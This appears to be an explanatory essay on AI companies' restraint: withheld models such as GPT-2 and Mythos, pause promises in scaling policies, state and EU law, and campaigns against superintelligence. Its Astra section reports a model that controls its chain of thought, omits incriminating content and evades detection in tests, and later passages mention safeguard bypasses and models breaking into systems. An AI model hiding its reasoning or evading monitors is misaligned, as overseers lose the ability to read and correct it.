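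In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used such a design, called *recurrent depth* or a *looped transformer*, in part of Astra. A looped transformer passes information through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Intermediate results can return to earlier layers without being written out as text, so the model has less need to reason in words.

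Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. On those figures, a company that refused to use looped transformers would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. The studies cover the design in general, and Astra uses it only in part. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy, which gives companies a second commercial reason to want it.

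Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring, and he and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. It is hard to say who was right, because nobody had defined the red line. The position paper Pachocki signed suggested only that developers might consider whether to proceed with such a design and document the decision if they released the model.

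Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory and a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and said it would need technical specifications as well as political will. The fear is of a norm cascade in reverse, in which each company that adopts the design makes it harder for the others to hold out.

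Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

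Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, so the looped design may not be the main cause. Redwood had already warned campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on whether graders see the reasoning. Developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, so the new models may learn to leave out the same things from their reasoning. Rewarding a model for polished answers can change how it writes its reasoning too. A company could fully follow the rule about graders and still lose the ability to read its models' reasoning.

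Keeping a model's chain of thought easy to monitor also costs money. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more computing power to answer. OpenAI calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax", and a company that pays it alone is at a disadvantage to its rivals.

In November 2026 OpenAI began asking for a rule about results instead. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits for their models and not exceed them until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, "such as the development of a successor to CoT monitors" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, argues that the test for passing the first limit should focus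 on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

A rule of this kind would cover looped models as well as careless graders. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Early reports mentioned no other developer that had agreed. OpenAI has at least published many of its monitorability tests, so other companies can run them and report their own scores.

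## Withheld models and promises to pause, 2019 to early 2026

AI companies have withheld models several times since 2019. From 2023, some also promised to stop building new ones if their safeguards fell behind, though the first company to make that promise weakened it in February 2026. Withholding a finished model is a bigger sacrifice than keeping a model's reasoning away from its graders, which doesn't stop a company from selling the model the same week. A company that stops building new models could lose its place among the leaders.

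### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage a user typed, sometimes coherently for a page. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published only a version about 8% of that size. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that few would do so at first, and that the field would have time to discuss what to publish.

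OpenAI initially said only that it would discuss its release strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes "staged release" as a revision OpenAI made that May, when it published a version with 345 million parameters. A 774-million-parameter version followed in August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and gave four research institutions access to the unreleased model. By November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other developers had by then published larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give others a complete example of a staged release to study.

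For a few months, other developers followed OpenAI's example. In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, adopted a similar approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built a comparable model called Grover, did too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced he would release his own replica, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, partly because he did not want to undermine the first attempt at a norm of restraint.

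Later that August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, published a full-sized copy. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied without endorsing their views. They argued that OpenAI's secrecy gave little protection because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Much of what they needed came from Grover, whose code they adapted, although Grover's team had followed OpenAI's restraint. The dataset they built was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

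A norm against publication is fragile because once one group publishes a model's weights (the trained parameters), anyone can download them.

### Ridicule for holding back

AI researchers had a strong norm of publishing their work, so in 2019 OpenAI drew stigma for withholding its own. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies, The Next Web reported. Other researchers joked that they too had made a breakthrough too dangerous to share, according to The Lowdown Blog (2019). Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive, VentureBeat reported.

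OpenAI had briefed journalists under an embargo, but Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. OpenAI's critics therefore could not test whether the danger was real. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, two OpenAI researchers, did not claim to know either. They said they were being cautious because they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm.

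Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later had doubts. In June 2024, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, he wrote that using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present is a big problem (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still supported OpenAI's 2019 request that governments monitor AI more systematically.

Apart from this ridicule, the restriction did OpenAI little harm, because it had no paying customers for GPT-2. The benefit of the delay is also unclear. Nothing bad happened after the full release, but if the model was harmless, OpenAI could have safely released it in full in February.

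### Mythos and the 200 organisations

Amodei had also worked on GPT-2. On 7 April 2026 his company, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

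Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, argues that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it did not know what the model could do, while Anthropic withheld Mythos because it did know. Outsiders could also check part of Anthropic's claim, since the maintainers of OpenBSD and other software had confirmed and fixed some of the flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's word partly because so many large technology companies had agreed to take part and a false claim would quickly have backfired. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was less impressed, pointing out that Anthropic had not reported how often Mythos raised false alarms or compared it with the tools programmers already use to find bugs.

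Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and its rival Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). A token is a word or part of one. In early June the company invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that this brought the total to around 200, in over 15 countries. Anthropic was therefore selling the model to selected organisations, a milder restraint than withholding it from everyone.

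Anthropic released the same class of model in two versions later in June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 remained limited to the chosen organisations, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced that arrangement with three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for.

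According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June. He gave no figure for lost revenue. Mythos did lead on 17 of 18 benchmarks in Anthropic's own tests. But R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision to wait, because Anthropic was already rationing its existing models. If Anthropic could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos, it gave up less than Amodei suggested.

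The lead did not last long. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, compared with six months for the first public copy of GPT-2. Partners had used some of that time to fix flaws, a practical benefit that OpenAI's delay did not have. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog.

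### Astra's cyber features

OpenAI imposed a similar restriction in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety framework. The company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access over time through a programme called Daybreak. It does not seem to have given a figure for what the restriction cost.

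OpenAI began vetting people who wanted to use its models for security work in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it did not simply copy Anthropic. Both companies faced the same problem, and a model that breaks into customers' computers is bad for business as well as for society. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, the day after the Mythos announcement, but it was weaker than the leading public models, so its release doesn't show whether Meta would have held back a model as capable as Mythos.

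Neither restriction stopped the companies from training more capable models.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of conditional promises. If tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place before going further. The safeguards came in levels, modelled on the containment levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

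This was a promise of unilateral restraint. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea and urged other companies to adopt it. The British government asked leading developers to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, promising not to develop a model further if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

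Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. The signatories included Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. It was the broadest promise to stop that AI companies had made, but each company could choose its own thresholds, and no court could enforce the commitments.

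The leading companies soon added conditions about their rivals:

| Policy | What a rival's conduct changes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Nothing, short of an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
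| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It delays development only while it believes it has a significant lead |

By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, none of the three still had an unqualified promise. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the condition central to the policy, where it had previously been marginal. The 2023 wording required a pause if safeguards were not ready. Under the new wording, Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that the risk of catastrophe was significant and that it had a significant lead, and it could resume once it no longer believed it had that lead.

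Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum about military uses on the same day. There is no good evidence that one decision influenced the other. That week, Anthropic defended two limits on how customers could use its models while loosening its limit on building them.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that tests could not reliably show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that some of the security measures it had expected to need were beyond any single company, and that governments had not stepped in as it had hoped. Anthropic instead promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with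 outside review in some cases.

The first argument has some support in Roussel and colleagues' game, where dropping out against an equal rival who keeps racing lowers the total risk only slightly. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic had several capable rivals and made the promise anyway. Since then, Anthropic had come closer to having to give something up to keep the promise.

Anthropic never announced a pause under the old wording. It came closest in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. It released the model with stronger safeguards, so the promise made the company prepare. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for models at that risk level so that it no longer covered some attacks by insiders. A company that must either stop or reinterpret its rule has a strong motive to reinterpret it.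 Anthropic's defenders could reasonably say that version 3.0 is at least more honest about what the company would do.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time he was worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually without clear thresholds and no single moment would raise an alarm. Anthropic had replaced a clear rule, like the one in the anti-satellite pledge, with a judgement that outsiders cannot check. Outsiders can't easily see the lead either, because companies keep their best models private for months.

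Amodei says Anthropic had a lead of several months in February 2026, the month it adopted the new condition. It restricted the release of Mythos but kept developing models, and had successors on the market by June. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has not explained how he would recognise that point, or why anyone should expect him to stop when he reached it. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work later in 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

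### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023. These covered matters such as outside testing, security and labelling AI-made content. The paper used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

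A zero here means the company disclosed nothing relevant, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it scores the same as one that leaves them unprotected. The scores are still useful, because rivals have little reason to match a promise that nobody outside the company can check. None of the eight commitments included a duty to pause.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. Many of the frameworks did not specify the level of capability at which development would pause, which was one of the most common gaps. Most of the companies had therefore promised in Seoul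 to stop development in extreme cases without defining those cases well enough for anyone to show that they had broken the promise.

This study grades documents, so a company could score well with a good framework and then ignore it. Conduct is harder to score, though some lapses were visible. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework and published one in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a full safety report on it several weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which it denied. Neither company seems to have lost customers over these delays.

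### What became law

California turned part of these promises into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes these two laws and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported.

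Legislators had tried to include a duty to stop. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban, which was removed when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to bring the law closer to California's.

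SB 53 does create an indirect duty to stop, because a company that breaks a promise to pause in its published framework could be breaking the law. But the company decides what to write, and can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that companies will write one document for the law and keep another "for real". A company gains little legally by putting its strictest promises in the document that a state can enforce.

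In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Before 2026 the argument would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but under SB 53 it was about whether the company had broken the law by violating a rule it wrote itself.

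Laws have been slower to require audits than publication and reporting. California requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but does not make them hire any. The European Union goes further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models and protect them from theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which asks for independent outside evaluators in most cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused.

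European law also has something close to a duty to stop. Signatories of the code may proceed with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and the European Commission, which has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company still sets the criteria for acceptable risk, much as it did under the Seoul commitments. In California and New York, the law has broadly taken over publication, reporting and audit but not stopping, though California left audit mostly voluntary.

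### A stop by order

The United States has also stopped AI models without a safety law, by using export controls. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

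The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the method had exposed only a few known, minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that judging every company by this standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The department withdrew the restriction 18 days later (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Anthropic restored access worldwide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

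Anthropic did not object to the power itself, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's essay proposes mandatory outside testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could worsen them. It would also let the government block or reverse a release. The proposal would create a binding duty to stop selling a dangerous model, but Anthropic's 2023 promise had also covered training such a model.

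A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, was narrower still. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department seek a halt, and only from a federal judge. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

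## The campaign to make building superintelligence disreputable

Campaigners outside the companies want developers to give up building superintelligence, which is much more than Anthropic's draft bill offered. Some also want friends, recruits and investors to think badly of anyone who carries on.

### Three public statements

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Roussel and colleagues, more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. No laboratory announced a pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of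 the letter, not agreeing to hold back. Musk launched a new AI developer, xAI, in July.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. In one sentence, hundreds of researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, but they gave up little by doing so, since the statement doesn't require anyone to stop anything. Eight days later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first international summit on AI safety. The statement was probably not the only reason, since he had met the same three executives the week before it appeared.

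The wider public barely reacted. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that few people searched online for "AI extinction" after either statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots.

FLI's next statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the retired head of the American armed forces, evangelical leaders, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former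 strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. FLI's signature counts differ, with 71,390 on the statement's website in July 2026, including 5,000 from another group's petition, and 134,015 on a list of FLI letters.

The top executives of the leading AI companies did not sign, but one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, did, according to Particle News. The heads of three of those companies had agreed in 2023 that AI might cause extinction, but they did not agree that everyone should therefore stop.

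The two conditions closely resemble those that scientists set for gene-edited babies in 2015, and again nobody has said who decides when they are met. The signatories don't fully agree on what they asked for. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's press release (Hardin, 2026), quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. "Superintelligence" is clear as a slogan but hard to use as a limit, because a developer can't know before training a model whether it will outperform all humans at most mental tasks.

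No developer renounced the goal in the following year, but some legislators took up the demand. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a campaign group with its own draft bill to promote, calls Sobel's bill the world's first of its kind in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Bills from individual British members rarely become law unless the government supports them. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with the same aim.

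Some later appeals asked for less. Online video creators led the *Team Human* pledge in autumn 2026. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a "global slowdown through international agreements". bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that in October about 400 scientists, again including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain models that can carry out cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, and has argued that the year's security incidents were mostly engineering failures.

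### What common knowledge could change

FLI says the superintelligence statement aims to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures object. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose half the engineers at a company privately think its goal is reckless, but each assumes the others support it. Nobody speaks up, which reinforces the assumption. A public list of objectors can lead them to speak up, because everyone who reads it knows their colleagues can read it too.

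The Center for AI Safety had a similar aim in 2023, when it listed people who took the risks seriously. FLI's list is a step closer to a norm because it names people who oppose the work, whereas someone can believe that something is dangerous without expecting others to refrain from it.

The list does less to help rivals trust each other, since OpenAI can learn nothing about Anthropic's plans from 70,000 outsiders' signatures. The roughly 1,100 AI company employees who signed a milder statement in July 2026 were better placed to provide such information. FLI's list seems more useful to politicians, since a Republican senator can point to Bannon's name on it and a Democrat to Rice's.

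### Geoffrey Miller's case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks public disapproval could do what treaties and safety research have not. In May 2023 he predicted a backlash in which people would see AI research as evil, and argued that this would make human-level AI much less likely by 2043. By 2025 he was urging campaigners to condemn the people who lead, staff, fund and defend the industry, and then to offer to accept them again if they left and blew the whistle.

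Miller claims that moral disgust spreads faster than law and needs no inspectors. People have learned from novels and films since *Frankenstein* to fear thinking machines, so mass unemployment, repellent sexual uses or an AI-assisted massacre would give that fear a new target. Relatives and colleagues would then watch for offenders, and governments would find it much easier to pass a ban.

One critic replied that only a stigma as near-universal as the one on incest would be strong enough. Pornography carries a weaker stigma and still makes a great deal of money. Miller answered that a pornographic film needs only a few performers and a few thousand dollars of equipment, whereas advanced AI needs large investments, scarce specialists and data centres, and disapproval could cut off all three. This is a good answer for frontier models. But when funding is so concentrated, a single rich investor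 who doesn't care what people think can keep a developer going. Older models also soon become cheap to copy, as GPT-2 did.

Miller also argues that AI researchers are unusually easy to shame, because they are used to admiration and could earn a good living in cybersecurity or computer games instead. Psychologists who study the genetics of intelligence, by contrast, have learned to live with decades of hostility.

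The obvious problem with the campaign is that the most conscientious researchers would leave first, and less careful people would replace them. Miller replies that little would be lost, because careful people have worked inside the companies for a decade while AI's capabilities pulled further ahead of safety. This is hard to test, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. But there is some evidence against him. For example, OpenAI's own staff found and disclosed that the company's graders had seen models' reasoning.

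Disgust also spreads by association, so Miller expects investors, chip suppliers, lawyers and landlords to keep their distance too. Critics object that the work would move to companies or countries that don't mind, much as Clearview kept selling facial recognition to the police after IBM stopped. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. The think tank pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

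In 2023 Miller replied that the United States was the only significant competitor, so American companies could end the race by no longer driving it. His view was reasonable then, but it has become much less plausible, as the Chinese model GLM-5.3 showed.

Miller's critics finally argue that AI will always have defenders, because every small improvement in how well a model reads or writes is worth money to somebody. Miller called the immense benefits of human-level AI a speculative claim held on faith, and said that political condemnation had crushed other promising fields of research before their benefits arrived. His answer is more convincing for superintelligence, which nobody has used, than for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use. Campaigners therefore separate the two, and Hardin praises "controllable AI tools" for health and energy. But the same companies develop both,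 with the same staff and chips, and sales of the tools help pay for research on superintelligence.

### The human cloning analogy

Miller gives human cloning as an example of a stigma that quickly produced law. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. People were appalled at the idea of cloning a human being, many countries banned it, and nobody is known to have done it.

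Human cloning was much easier to give up than AI would be. A cloned child would earn almost nobody any money and give no country an advantage over its rivals. Cloning was also barely possible, since Dolly was the only lamb that survived from 277 attempts, so some of what looks like restraint was inability. A cloned baby is clearly defined and takes specialised skills to make, whereas AI runs on computers that the rest of the economy also needs.

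The law also followed less smoothly than Miller suggests. Governments at the United Nations could not agree on a treaty because they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34. The United States never enacted a federal ban.

### The people who left

If shame were already shrinking the industry, one would expect resignations. The best-known so far is Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry.

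Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic. He had been there for only four months, and the first of his shares would have vested two months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

Some of his former colleagues agreed with much of this and stayed. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what the staff believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but added that the risk from present models was low. Coxon had already given a reason people with such beliefs might stay, writing that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes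 but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. Disapproval has little effect on people who think that leaving would make the outcome worse.

Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier warnings that made much the same argument. Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better, because the public had turned against data centres that spring. He also suggests an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence for it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence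 for or against Coxon's argument. It is also a poor measure of how many people agreed with him, since views include people who scrolled past and count some people more than once.

These resignations look more like a cause of stigma than a result of it. Coxon left because of what he believed, and nobody seems to have shamed him into it. Several people who had resigned earlier stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI at the same time, founded another AI company.

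Companies rarely publish figures on who leaves or why. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses career histories, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for two years and OpenAI 67%, and that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. This fits Amodei's claim that recruits reward responsible practices, though it may also reflect Anthropic's growth. The engineers who moved were still working for frontier developers. High pay can also outweigh a preference for responsible employers. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

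### Protesters, customers and investors

Protests against superintelligence have been small. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Neither company changed its plans.

A consumer boycott had a more visible effect, but it was over a different issue. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract in February 2026, people who were already campaigning against the company urged users to cancel ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, found that the number of Americans deleting the app rose 295% in a day. Many users switched to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's download chart, so the boycott helped another company that was also trying to build more powerful AI.

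There is little sign that investors share Miller's disgust, given the size of the share listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing.

Opposition to data centres has obstructed the industry far more. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction that summer. But many opponents worry about electricity bills, and a company can meet that objection by paying for its own power or building elsewhere.

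### What the public thinks

Most Americans tell pollsters they want superintelligence delayed. Campaigners commissioned or published the two most relevant polls, FLI's and one that accompanies *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a March 2026 statement of principles.

| Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Americans | 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction |
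| Seismic Foundation, June 2025 | About 2,000 people in each of five Western countries | 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity |
| FLI, autumn 2025 | About 2,000 American adults | 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | 1,004 likely American voters, from web panels | 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until conditions are met |
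| Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 | Americans | 64% said it is not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" |

The two polls used different questions and surveyed different groups, so the rise from 64% to 69% doesn't show that opinion hardened. The wording also favours delay, since few people will say they want a technology before it is safe. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but FLI's poll found only that 5% supported the present lack of regulation. His 95% therefore includes anyone who wants ordinary safety tests but no ban.

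A bigger difficulty for campaigners is that people who hold these views give them low priority, and politicians can safely ignore a demand that few people vote on, even if most voters support it. When the Seismic Foundation asked people to name important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

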